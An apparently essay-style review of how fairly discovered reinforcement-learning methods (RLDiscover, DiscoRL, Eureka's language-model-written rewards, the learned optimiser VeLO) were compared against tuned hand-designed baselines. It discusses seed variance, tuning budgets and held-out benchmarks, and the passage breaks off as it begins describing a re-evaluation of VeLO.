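The paper reports no such search. Its appendices describe a "matched-budget" protocol, but it only compares versions of RLDiscover, each given the same 240 candidates or the same compute. SAC, PPO and DQN were not each tuned over 240 hyperparameter settings, although the same three stages could have screened them. The open-source SAC programs also ran at RLDiscover's settings, so they are strong baselines but were not re-tuned.

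### Gains from the strong start

Evolution raised the score of all nine open-source programs, three of them by at least 20%. If the search had done nothing and the final tests were independent of it, the chance of nine gains out of nine would be 1 in 512. This is reasonable evidence that the search found something beyond repairs to weak code.

The individual gains are much less certain because each score is an average of only three training runs. Six of the nine gains are smaller than the combined spread between seeds, including the 20% gains on Hopper and cheetah-run. Ant's 27% gain is 1.34 times the combined spread. Only the 2.6% gain on walker-run would be significant in a standard t-test, and only if the scores before and after evolution were about equally variable.

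Even an average over five seeds can mislead. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts that *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

Selection could also have produced some of the small gains, because the search picks its winner from the five finalists by their scores. Li and colleagues re-tested most winners. On the PPO and DQN tasks, the new score was lower than the selection score in seven of nine cases, as expected. However, the re-tests used the same three seed numbers, and the list of re-tested SAC results leaves out Ant, the task with the largest gain from a strong start.

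Scores from other sources don't settle whether the large gains are real. RLDiscover raised the open-source SAC's Hopper score from 2,360 to 2,830, but Tianshou lists four higher results for ordinary SAC, between 2,997 and 3,542. Yet SLM Lab ran SAC with tuned settings for three million steps on the same task version as RLDiscover, and it averaged only 1,417 at the end of training.

### Changes that recur

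Similar changes appeared in searches on different tasks and from both starts. The most common was a robust critic loss, found in 16 of the 17 SAC winners. Under squared error, one prediction that is off by 10 counts as much as 100 predictions that are off by 1. The Huber loss, a typical robust alternative, uses

error² / 2 when the error is at most δ, and δ × (error − δ / 2) when it is larger

with the error taken as a positive number. Its gradient never exceeds δ, so a few bad predictions can't dominate an update. This is plausibly useful in SAC, where the critic learns from targets that are themselves partly its own guesses. Eight of the nine PPO and DQN winners also had a robust loss.

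The recurrence of the robust loss would be stronger evidence if the searches had been independent. But they used a language model that was presumably trained on many texts about Huber losses, so it may generate them often. RLDiscover's merging step also keeps a change whenever the score does not fall, which lets harmless changes accumulate. Li and colleagues say they analysed the better of the two winners for each task, which on Ant would be the one evolved from CleanRL. The Ant program in their analysis kept the squared-error loss, so the largest gain from a strong baseline may have had nothing to do with the robust loss, the most common discovery.

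The second most common change was to how SAC combines its two critics' estimates. SAC normally uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating returns. Twelve of the 17 winners blended it with a more optimistic one, in proportions that usually changed during training. Locomotion programs generally shifted from the optimistic estimate toward the lower one, while programs for robot arms and driving did the opposite. This looks more like a setting that needs tuning for each kind of task than a general improvement to SAC. A sweep over a fixed blending weight would have been a useful control.

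### Transfer to other tasks

Li and colleagues tested four evolved SAC programs on the eight locomotion tasks that each had not been evolved on. Transfer is better evidence than recurrence, because a program can't adapt to a task that its search never used. They measured success against their own weaker SAC, but their figures also allow a comparison with the untouched open-source programs:

| Program evolved on | Tasks where it beat their own SAC | Tasks where it beat open-source SAC |
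|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Walker2d (earlier winner) | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Total | 22 of 32 | 10 of 32 |

Most of the successful transfers no longer count as successes against the stronger baseline. This comparison puts the discovered changes at a disadvantage because the evolved programs still ran inside the weaker implementation. The same changes might do better in CleanRL's code.

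A few transfers remain impressive. The program evolved on walker-walk, a simple task, scored about 6,950 on Humanoid, compared with 5,160 for CleanRL and 5,640 for the program evolved on Humanoid from CleanRL's code. On Ant it scored about 5,650, again beating both CleanRL and the program evolved from it. These are two of the best results out of 32, with three seeds each, so they may be partly luck. But weak baseline code can't explain them, and they are probably the project's best evidence that evolution improved SAC itself.

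## DiscoRL against hand-designed agents on Atari and unseen benchmarks

RLDiscover's most persuasive results came from running evolved programs on tasks that their search had not used. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) provides similar evidence on a far larger scale. Its system, DiscoRL, learned an update rule that scored higher on Atari than earlier hand-designed methods and also did well on benchmarks outside its discovery set. The comparisons relied heavily on scores published by other researchers. Such baselines are unlikely to be badly tuned, but they may differ from DiscoRL in much more than the update rule.

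### Targets in place of a formula

The discovered losses in the earlier comparisons mostly use quantities that researchers had already defined, such as PPO's advantage. Like many agents, DiscoRL's agent outputs a policy and an estimate of each action's value, but it also outputs two vectors, y and z, that have no assigned meaning. y depends on the observation, and z depends on both the observation and the action.

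A second neural network, called the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of experience: the agent's outputs, the rewards and the points where episodes ended. It then computes targets for the policy and both vectors, and the agent's loss is

D(target policy, policy) + D(target y, y) + D(target z, z) + auxiliary terms

where D is a divergence that is zero when its two arguments agree. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.10 and the target is 0.30. With the usual divergence, the gradient with respect to the action's raw score is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, so a training step makes the action more likely.

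The meta-network processes the experience backwards, so an agent's later predictions can shape the targets for earlier ones, which is called bootstrapping. DQN bootstraps with a fixed formula, adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. DiscoRL had to learn its own version, and also what y and z should predict. Oh and colleagues found that the learned predictions often spiked before large rewards and carried information about how varied the policy's later actions would be. They argue that a search over targets can express strictly more than a search over a single scalar loss. But *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) points out that people designed the agent's architecture, the auxiliary terms and the form of the divergence.

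The outer loop trains many agents at once, each in its own environment and all sharing one meta-network. The meta-network starts with random weights and improves by following the gradient of the agents' returns back through their updates. LPO's search, by contrast, started from PPO. Learned Policy Gradient, a forerunner of DiscoRL, also learned both what to predict and how to learn from those predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained it on simple tasks such as grid worlds and then applied it to Atari.

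### The Atari score

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with it reached a human-normalised interquartile mean of 13.86. Human normalisation puts each game's score on a linear scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the normalised scores and averages the rest.

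The choice of summary matters because Atari scores vary widely. The next table shows approximate normalised scores on four games, calculated from results in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025). BTR descends from DQN, and RISE adds a form of memory to BTR. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment, and MEME is a DeepMind agent built for exploration.

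| Game | BTR | BTR with RISE | DreamerV3 | MEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 26.7 | 40.1 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 18.1 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Boxing | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Bank Heist | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Mean | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 11.4 |
| Interquartile mean | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 9.4 |

DreamerV3 has the highest mean of the four because of one game, and BTR has the highest interquartile mean. (Four games are far too few for a comparison with Disco57's 13.86.)

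Disco57 learned from the same Atari games it is tested on, so Atari is not a held-out benchmark for it. Hand-designed algorithms share some of this advantage, since researchers have spent years developing them on Atari. But Disco57's meta-network can fit those games with hundreds of thousands of weights, compared with a few dozen settings for a hand-designed algorithm.

The discovery run used 128 agents and 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, or about 65,500 core-hours. The best rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps per game, 34.2 billion in total. A full Atari training run takes 200 million steps per game, so a baseline's developers could have used the same amount of experience to try three settings across the whole benchmark. Measured by experience, DiscoRL's search was small, but each step took more computation than in ordinary training, and the total leaves out any earlier experiments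 Oh and colleagues needed to get the method working.

### Published scores as baselines

*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo et al., 2024) notes that researchers typically either inherit hyperparameters from earlier methods or tune them for the method they are proposing. A baseline rerun in a competitor's paper is likely to have inherited settings, while a score from the paper that introduced the method probably benefited from tuning. The difference can be large, as with SAC's HalfCheetah score, which is more than four times as high in its own paper as in a rival's. Using scores from the baselines' original papers is therefore a real defence against unequal tuning.

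The defence works only on benchmarks where developers tuned their own method, and it introduces other differences. The 2025 Atari results above use each agent's final score, while some earlier work reported the best score during training. They also use sticky actions, meaning the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Published scores may differ on either point, so they aren't always comparable.

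Agents also differ in network design. Adding RISE, which changes an agent's network but not its learning rule, raised BTR's Asterix score by half and lowered its Breakout score by 17%. DiscoRL's Atari agents used a large convolutional network. If a published baseline used a smaller or older one, part of the gap between their scores is due to the network, and even careful tuning of the baseline would not have removed that part.

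A better-controlled experiment would keep DiscoRL's network, data and training length, and replace only the meta-network's targets with a tuned hand-designed loss. Kirsch and colleagues ran this kind of test on MetaGenRL by swapping in REINFORCE. The DiscoRL experiment could use Google DeepMind's code release, *DiscoRL* (2025), which has a generic agent that can train with the discovered rule, an actor-critic rule or a policy gradient. No one appears to have published results for such a swap on Atari with tuned settings.

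DeepMind's project page doesn't report a tuning budget for the baselines or for DiscoRL's settings. Users of the discovered rule still have settings to tune: the learning rate, the network and how often to reuse stored experience.

### Benchmarks outside the discovery set

Oh and colleagues then discovered a second rule, Disco103, on a wider set of 103 environments. Discovering it took 2,048 TPU cores and 60 hours, nearly twice the core-hours of Disco57. They froze both rules and used them to train new agents on benchmarks including ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels), DMLab-30 (first-person 3D tasks), Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles).

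| Benchmark | In Disco57's discovery set | In Disco103's discovery set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | yes | yes | Disco57 above published hand-designed rules, Disco103 similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen | no | yes | Disco57 above published methods, Disco103 higher still |
| DMLab-30 | no | yes | Disco103 above Disco57 |
| Crafter | no | no | Disco57 competitive, Disco103 at human level |
| NetHack | no | no | Disco57 third on a 2021 competition leaderboard |
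| Sokoban | no | no | Disco103 close to MuZero, a planning agent |

A gain on benchmarks outside the discovery set shows that the search didn't just find what works on its training games, but the gain could still come from a weak baseline. The agents' other settings also need to be chosen for each new benchmark, and if someone tunes them there for DiscoRL, the benchmark is no longer fully held out.

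The strongest result is on ProcGen. Disco57 was discovered on Atari alone, while developers of the published methods it beat could tune them on ProcGen, so the comparison probably favoured the baselines. The results on the three benchmarks that were not used to discover either rule are good but less decisive. Matching MuZero on Sokoban would be impressive for an agent that does no planning, but it is not a win over the best hand-designed method. On NetHack, the baselines were other teams' competition entries, which differed from DiscoRL in much more than their learning rules.

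The comparison between Disco103 and Disco57 avoids the baseline problem because both rules came from the same system. Disco103 scored higher on every reported benchmark except Atari, where the two were similar. This is good evidence that the discovered rule itself affects performance and that more varied training environments improve it, though Disco103 also had more discovery compute. The comparison can't show that either rule beats a well-tuned hand-designed one.

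### Independent tests against DQN

Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103 but not Disco57, so outside researchers can't retest the exact rule behind the Atari score of 13.86 without repeating its discovery. The released code includes only one game, Catch, in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Asystemoffields's PyTorch version of Disco103, *disco-103*, reaches a 99% catch rate on this game, which confirms that the weights work outside DeepMind's code. Nobody seems to have independently reproduced the Atari score.

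Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN on six tasks while testing a different discovered rule. All agents were small and trained for 4 million steps each. On the four Atari games, they received the console's memory as input instead of images. The table gives mean returns over five agents, and the last column shows the same kind of agent trained by a meta-network with random weights.

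| Task | Disco103 | DQN | Random meta-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −499 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 | −185 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 150 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 | 161 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 75 |

DQN won on four tasks, including Acrobot and LunarLander, the two outside Disco103's discovery set. Disco103's lead on Seaquest was well within the variation between agents. On Breakout, one of its discovery games, Disco103 barely beat an untrained meta-network.

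Gaspard's test isn't a replication, because DiscoRL's published Atari agents were much larger and trained on images for 200 million steps. Disco103 may also have been badly tuned. Gaspard used a learning rate of 0.01 for the discovered rules and describes no sweep for either side. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) lowered Disco103's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0003 on a larger version of Catch. Its final score rose from 0.974 to 0.995, but it took nearly four times as long to reach its own target level. DQN also had room to improve in Gaspard's test. The DQN baseline in the CG-FPD comparison scored higher on LunarLander and Acrobot, though those scores came from its best checkpoints.

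Luo also found that changing a single setting of the baseline could reverse a result. Luo trained agents on Catch and then swapped the effects of their actions. After the swap, Disco103's average score was 0.516 higher than DQN's. But the two methods stored different amounts of past experience, and DQN was presumably still learning from examples recorded under the old controls. When Luo gave both the same storage capacity, DQN scored 0.090 higher. Clearing the stored experience at the swap increased DQN's lead to 0.315, though in practice an agent would not know when to do this.

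Another of Luo's tests examines whether Disco103 has a better rule than the hand-designed algorithm A2C or just a feature that A2C lacks. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 on Catch, while Disco103 still scored above 0.8. Adding PopArt, an existing method for normalising value estimates, raised A2C's score to 0.996. But with rewards divided by 1,000, A2C stayed near zero even with PopArt, while Disco103 still scored above 0.8. PopArt therefore removed Disco103's advantage for large rewards but not for small ones.

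### A matched sweep with MAPPO

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) comes closest to measuring the tuning shortfall for both discovered and hand-designed objectives. Luo and Li trained pairs of cooperating agents with Disco103 or with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. For each method they tried three learning rates and three entropy settings, chose the best combination on one group of seeds, and measured its gain over the default on eight new seeds. The table gives the gains in average return over training.

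| Task | Method | Gain from tuning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation in wind | Disco103 | +0.001 | −0.021 to 0.027 |
| Flying in formation in wind | MAPPO | +0.062 | 0.002 to 0.121 |
| Navigation | Disco103 | +0.016 | −0.043 to 0.078 |
| Navigation | MAPPO | +0.121 | −0.012 to 0.268 |

Luo and Li ran this sweep to check that Disco103's behaviour did not come from poor default settings. The sweep also shows that a comparison at defaults would have been biased in Disco103's favour by about 0.06 on the first task and 0.11 on the second. The intervals are wide, and the navigation result for MAPPO could be noise. If the pattern holds, it supports the practical claim that the discovered rule works nearly as well without tuning as with it.

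MAPPO was usually ahead anyway. On three other multi-agent tasks, it beat a direct port of Disco103 in all 24 combinations of task and seed. Tuning is only part of the reason, because MAPPO's value estimates can use information from both agents. Removing this information in the wind task lowered MAPPO's average return by 0.218, more than three times the gain from tuning.

Training length mattered even more. On navigation, Disco103 trailed MAPPO by 1.10 after about 131,000 steps but led by 0.087 (1.829 to 1.742) after about a million. Short tests may therefore understate how well Disco103 performs, since Oh and colleagues discovered it using agents that trained for 20 to 200 million steps. Its late lead is smaller than the 0.121 that MAPPO gained from tuning on this task, though that gain is averaged over training rather than measured at the end. The lead also depends on the measure. After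 a million steps, both MAPPO agents reached their goals in 94.5% of episodes, while both Disco103 agents did so in 67.7%.

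## Rewards written by language models against rewards written by people

DiscoRL's agents learned from scores built into their games, but for a robot task, someone usually has to write the reward. Language models can now do this too. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported that rewards written by GPT-4 outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Each side had an advantage in this comparison. GPT-4 could try up to 400 rewards per task, but every agent was trained using PPO settings that researchers had tuned for the human rewards.

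### Training rewards and measures of success

A robot task often has a simple measure of success, such as 1 if the arm opens a door and 0 if it doesn't. This makes a poor training reward, because an untrained agent may never open the door by chance. Every attempt then scores 0, so the agent can't learn which attempts were better. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, such as moving the hand closer to the handle, which is known as reward shaping.

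A shaped reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated robot arm that wipes dirt off a table. The standard reward function also rewards the agent for touching the table, so an agent can collect more reward by leaving some dirt and staying in contact than by cleaning quickly. A reward should therefore be judged by how well agents do the task after training on it, not by how much of it they collect.

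Write F for the measure of success, and A(R, h) for the policy that a learning algorithm produces from reward R at hyperparameters h. Reward design looks for the R that maximises

F( A(R, h) )

Searching for a reward involves the same two loops as searching for a loss, except that the outer loop changes the reward R. The best R can depend on h, so comparing two rewards at a single h may favour the one better suited to that h.

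A reward search, like a loss search, can have the same effect as changing a hyperparameter. If SAC's bonus for varied actions has a fixed coefficient, multiplying the reward by 10 favours the same policies as dividing that coefficient by 10.

### How Eureka searches

GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code with the reward removed. It writes 16 rewards as Python functions, and PPO trains one agent on each. The reward whose agent scores highest on F goes back into the prompt, along with a summary of how F and each component of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions.

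Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, each producing 80 candidate rewards over five rounds. That is up to 400 candidates per task and 11,600 across all 29 tasks, although some had bugs and never ran. Each candidate that ran got one training run during the search. The final rewards, including the human ones, got five runs each.

GPT-4 changed both the formulas and the constants in its rewards. In one reward for turning an object, it changed the 20 in exp(−20 × rotation error) to 30, rewrote the term for the distance between the fingers and the object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. Part of the search was therefore ordinary tuning of constants, which an automatic optimiser could also have done on the human-written rewards.

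The result depended on the size of the search. GPT-4's best rewards were still worse on average than the human ones after the first round, and surpassed them only in later rounds. Feedback mattered as well as the number of attempts, since 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16.

### The 83% and 52% figures

Eighty-three percent of the 29 tasks is 24 tasks. Ma and colleagues also write that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator and on 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, for a total of 24. The 83% therefore appears to include ties.

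They also report an average improvement of 52%, based on a normalised score:

(Eureka's F − F with the sparse reward) / |human reward's F − F with the sparse reward|

The sparse reward is F itself, used directly for training. A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. Suppose the sparse reward gives 10% success, the human reward 20% and Eureka 40%. Eureka's score is 3, an improvement of 200%. If the human reward instead gives 80% and Eureka 100%, Eureka again beats the human reward by 20 points, but its score is only 1.29. The measure therefore gives most weight to tasks where the human reward barely improved on the sparse reward.

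To limit outliers, Ma and colleagues clipped each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The human-written reward scores 1, so Eureka could gain up to 2 on a task but lose no more than 1. With one task at each limit, the average would be 1.5, a 50% improvement. The average improvement is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical gain, though Eureka's overall advantage on the manipulation tasks was statistically significant.

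### What each side received

| | Human reward | Eureka's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tried | unknown | up to 400 per task |
| PPO settings | tuned for this reward | the same settings, unchanged |
| Role of F before the final test | unknown | guided every round |
| Entry in the comparison | the published reward | best of five searches |

The human rewards came with the benchmarks, and the researchers who designed the tasks wrote them. Ma and colleagues don't appear to report how many drafts these rewards went through. There were probably several, because people usually design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial and error in all eight publications whose researchers described their process. Still, few people would write 400 versions of a reward by hand and train agents on each.

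An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives a rough idea of what more search could have done for the human rewards. On several manipulation tasks, they replaced GPT-4's first round with the human reward and continued the search from there. The result beat both the original human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. The published human rewards could evidently have been improved, but they were also better starting points than GPT-4's own first attempts. Searching only over the human rewards' weights would have shown how much of the gain came from new formulas.

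The PPO settings favoured the human-written rewards. Ma and colleagues kept each task's original settings, and acknowledge that the task's developers had tuned them to make the human rewards work well. They suspect that this is why agents trained less smoothly on Eureka's rewards. But the disadvantage may have been small because, as with losses evolved under PPO's settings, the search had selected rewards that worked under those settings. The scoring may also have offset it, because they took the highest of ten checkpoints from each run, which favours rewards whose results fluctuate.

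Using F to guide the search favoured Eureka wherever the human designers wanted something more than a high F. On the Humanoid running task, F measures only forward speed. Ma and colleagues trained another Humanoid agent with a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's comments on its gait. This agent ran a little slower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the agent trained with the best Eureka reward. A human reward that trades some speed for a safer gait would likewise score lower on F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Eureka needs an existing measure of success and can't define good performance without one.

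This objection is weaker for the manipulation tasks, where F mostly measures whether the hands completed the task. Eureka's gains were largest on these tasks, so a mismatch between F and the designers' aims is unlikely to explain most of its advantage.

### Tuning rewards and hyperparameters together

Dierkes and colleagues ran the missing kind of control, though without a language model. They kept the reward formulas that people had written for four tasks. In separate searches, an optimiser tuned the weights on the formulas' terms (three to seven per task), the learning algorithm's hyperparameters (seven for PPO, four for SAC), or both together.

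Every search had the same budget, equivalent to 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC. The optimiser tried many configurations in short runs and gave longer runs to the promising ones. Dierkes and colleagues repeated each search five times and trained ten new agents with the best configuration from each. The table gives median results on each task's measure of success: landing time for LunarLander (lower is better), distance travelled for Ant and Humanoid, and dirt removed for Wipe.

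| Algorithm and task | Neither tuned | Reward weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, LunarLander | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| PPO, Ant | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| SAC, LunarLander | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| SAC, Wipe | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

The results for SAC on Humanoid show how much a reported gain can depend on who gets tuned. A researcher who searched for a better reward and left SAC's settings alone would have found a gain of 61% over the default reward. Re-tuning SAC for the default reward cuts the new reward's lead to 8%. But the new reward then runs at settings chosen for the old one, and when both rewards have tuned settings, the lead is 24%. (The reward search on this task also adjusted the overall scale of the reward, so some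 of the 61% may really come from changing SAC's exploration.)

With PPO on the same task, the order reverses. The new reward beats the default by 6% at the baseline settings, loses by 362 points when PPO is re-tuned only for the default, and wins by 13% when PPO is tuned for each reward. On Wipe, a new reward leads the default by 7% before re-tuning, falls well behind when only the default is re-tuned, and leads by only 3% when both are tuned.

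The untuned settings in the first column came from public collections and earlier sweeps, and Dierkes and colleagues had improved some of them further. Tuning them again still increased the distance PPO's Ant travelled by 20%. Part of this gain could come from the change of goal, since earlier researchers had tuned for the default reward rather than distance. But the return on the default reward also rose by 15%, so the published settings were not the best even for their original purpose.

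Dierkes and colleagues found that joint tuning matched or beat either search alone, except on Ant with PPO, where tuning only the hyperparameters did slightly better. Joint tuning needed little extra compute, even though there were more values to choose. In most of the SAC experiments, it had caught up with the better of the two separate searches after about a third of the budget.

Results also varied a great deal from one search to the next. The best PPO configuration found for LunarLander landed in 207 steps and kept all the baseline hyperparameters, so it evidently came from a search over reward weights alone. Yet the median result of the main reward-only search was 287 steps, worse than no tuning. Eureka's main results use the best of five searches, and on LunarLander that choice would have ranked the weakest method first.

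These experiments changed only the weights in a fixed formula, while GPT-4 can add new terms. Eureka's gains may therefore survive re-tuning better than the gains in the table did. Testing this would require tuning PPO separately for the human-written reward and the GPT-4-written reward on each task.

### Rewards that people overfit to one algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the ranking of rewards depends on the learning algorithm. The experiment used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its success is measured by the number of steps it spends fed. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

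They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the value of each action, and ranked the rewards by success. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
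| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to DDQN, a variant of DQN | 107 | −0.04 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that about 54% of reward pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The ranking of rewards at a discount of 0.99 therefore barely predicted their ranking at 0.8.

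Noise probably lowered these correlations. Each score was an average of ten runs, and many of the 5,196 rewards may have been about equally good, so their order could have changed by chance. Ranking the same rewards twice at identical settings would have shown how large this effect was. But some differences were certainly real, because when Booth and colleagues retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times, one reward produced roughly seven times as many fed steps at a discount of 0.8 as at 0.99.

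Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted a reward that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had overfit it by the study's definition. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

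This broad definition counts a reward as overfit if an earlier attempt by the same participant did much better with any one of three standard algorithms, even if the final choice was best with the participant's own algorithm. A comparison that looks fair can go wrong in the same way. Someone can pick a sensible reward for one algorithm and publish it with a benchmark, leaving everyone who later uses a different algorithm with a poor baseline.

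In Eureka, both rewards fit the same PPO settings. Developers had tuned PPO around the human-written reward, and the search selected GPT-4's reward under those settings. The result is therefore good evidence about which reward works better with those settings, but the other reward could do better under SAC or with a different discount factor.

### Later comparisons

Later work has made comparisons between automated methods fairer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods that use language models, including Eureka, on 21 robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 agents per search, and the sixth, which tests one reward at a time, trained four. On each benchmark, all six used the same learning algorithm and settings. Most of the methods performed similarly under these conditions. REvolve, whose evolutionary search was adapted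 for CG-FPD, was the strongest overall.

On two of the four benchmarks, the researchers deliberately left PPO at its library defaults. They explain that a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards. That choice makes sense for ranking reward-design methods, but it also means that how much a better reward helps depends on how weak the learner is. Tuning PPO could remove much of the need for a new reward on those tasks.

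The study doesn't include agents trained on the human rewards as competitors, so it can't show whether language models write better rewards than people. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) also gave several automated methods equal numbers of candidate rewards, but kept each task's published training settings.

A strong human baseline leaves less room for improvement. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compares agents trained with language-model rewards in a racing game against GT Sophy, an expert-level agent. With human feedback during the search, all ten runs produced agents that met the standards for clean driving, but only three beat GT Sophy. Without that feedback, three runs met the standards and one beat GT Sophy. Results from a single game are weak evidence about Eureka's 29 tasks, but beating GT Sophy is a harder test than beating a reward that came with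 a benchmark.

Eureka has since become a baseline itself. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) compares a new system, RoboForge, with a version of Eureka that runs two rounds of two candidates. The researchers chose four candidates to match the number of training runs that the other methods received, and they used a much newer language model, GPT-6 Astra. But four candidates are 5% of the number in one original Eureka search, which needed several rounds of 16 to overtake the human rewards.

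## The learned optimiser VeLO re-evaluated against tuned optimisers

VeLO is a learned optimiser from Google. It determines how a model's parameters move once the gradient is known, but it does not change the loss or reward that determines what the model learns to do, so it is not a discovered objective. It is still a part of training found through a very large search, and its developers reported that it outperformed hand-designed optimisers without any tuning. A separate group then retested that claim.

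### From Adam to VeLO

Plain gradient descent subtracts α times the gradient, α being the learning rate. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and another, v, of its square, and applies

θ ← θ − α × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay), and NAdamW adds a look-ahead form of momentum. Users often change α during training according to a schedule, typically a short rise followed by a long decay. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a neural network that reads the gradient and other measurements and outputs the change to each parameter.

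*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses two levels of network. For each block of parameters, such as one layer's weights, a recurrent network receives summary statistics, the current training loss and the fraction of training completed. It generates the weights of a tiny network, with four units per hidden layer, that computes the update to each parameter. The outer loop used VeLO to train models to completion on randomly generated tasks and adjusted it to lower the final training loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip).

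### How many trials each baseline had

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking under an hour to train on one chip, and on six larger workloads from the industry consortium MLCommons.

| Optimiser | Tasks | Trials per task | What the trials varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | all | 1 | nothing |
| Adam and 14 other hand-designed optimisers | 83 small | 15 each | learning rate |
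| NAdamW | 83 small | 1,000 | learning rate, averaging constants, ε, weight decay, schedule |
| OptList, a fixed list of good settings | 83 small | 10 | the entry on the list |
| Adam with a schedule | 6 MLCommons | 20 | learning rate and weight decay |

VeLO trained faster than learning-rate-tuned Adam on all 83 small tasks. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same training loss. A single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW runs on over 85% of the tasks. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam trials on five of the six MLCommons workloads.

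These baselines had far more tuning than PPO had in most comparisons of discovered losses, so a careless choice of learning rate can't explain VeLO's lead. The lack of a learning-rate schedule might explain part of it. Metz and colleagues list a schedule for NAdamW but not for the 15 optimisers with a tuned learning rate, which apparently kept a constant rate. VeLO takes the amount of training left as an input and shrinks its steps near the end, when its loss drops sharply. The speed-up measure can also make a modest gain look large, because Adam may need thousands of extra steps to reach a slightly lower loss once its loss curve has flattened.

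Metz and colleagues also reported failures. VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of 200,000 steps or longer. It trained an 8-billion-parameter language model worse than an untuned optimiser did. When PPO used VeLO to train Brax's Ant, the agent learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with default Adam. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged until the researchers added weight decay, which they acknowledged gives VeLO a hyperparameter to tune.

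### The re-evaluation

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) ran VeLO on four workloads from a later version of the MLCommons benchmark. The tasks were predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two versions of gradient descent with momentum, Heavy Ball and Nesterov.

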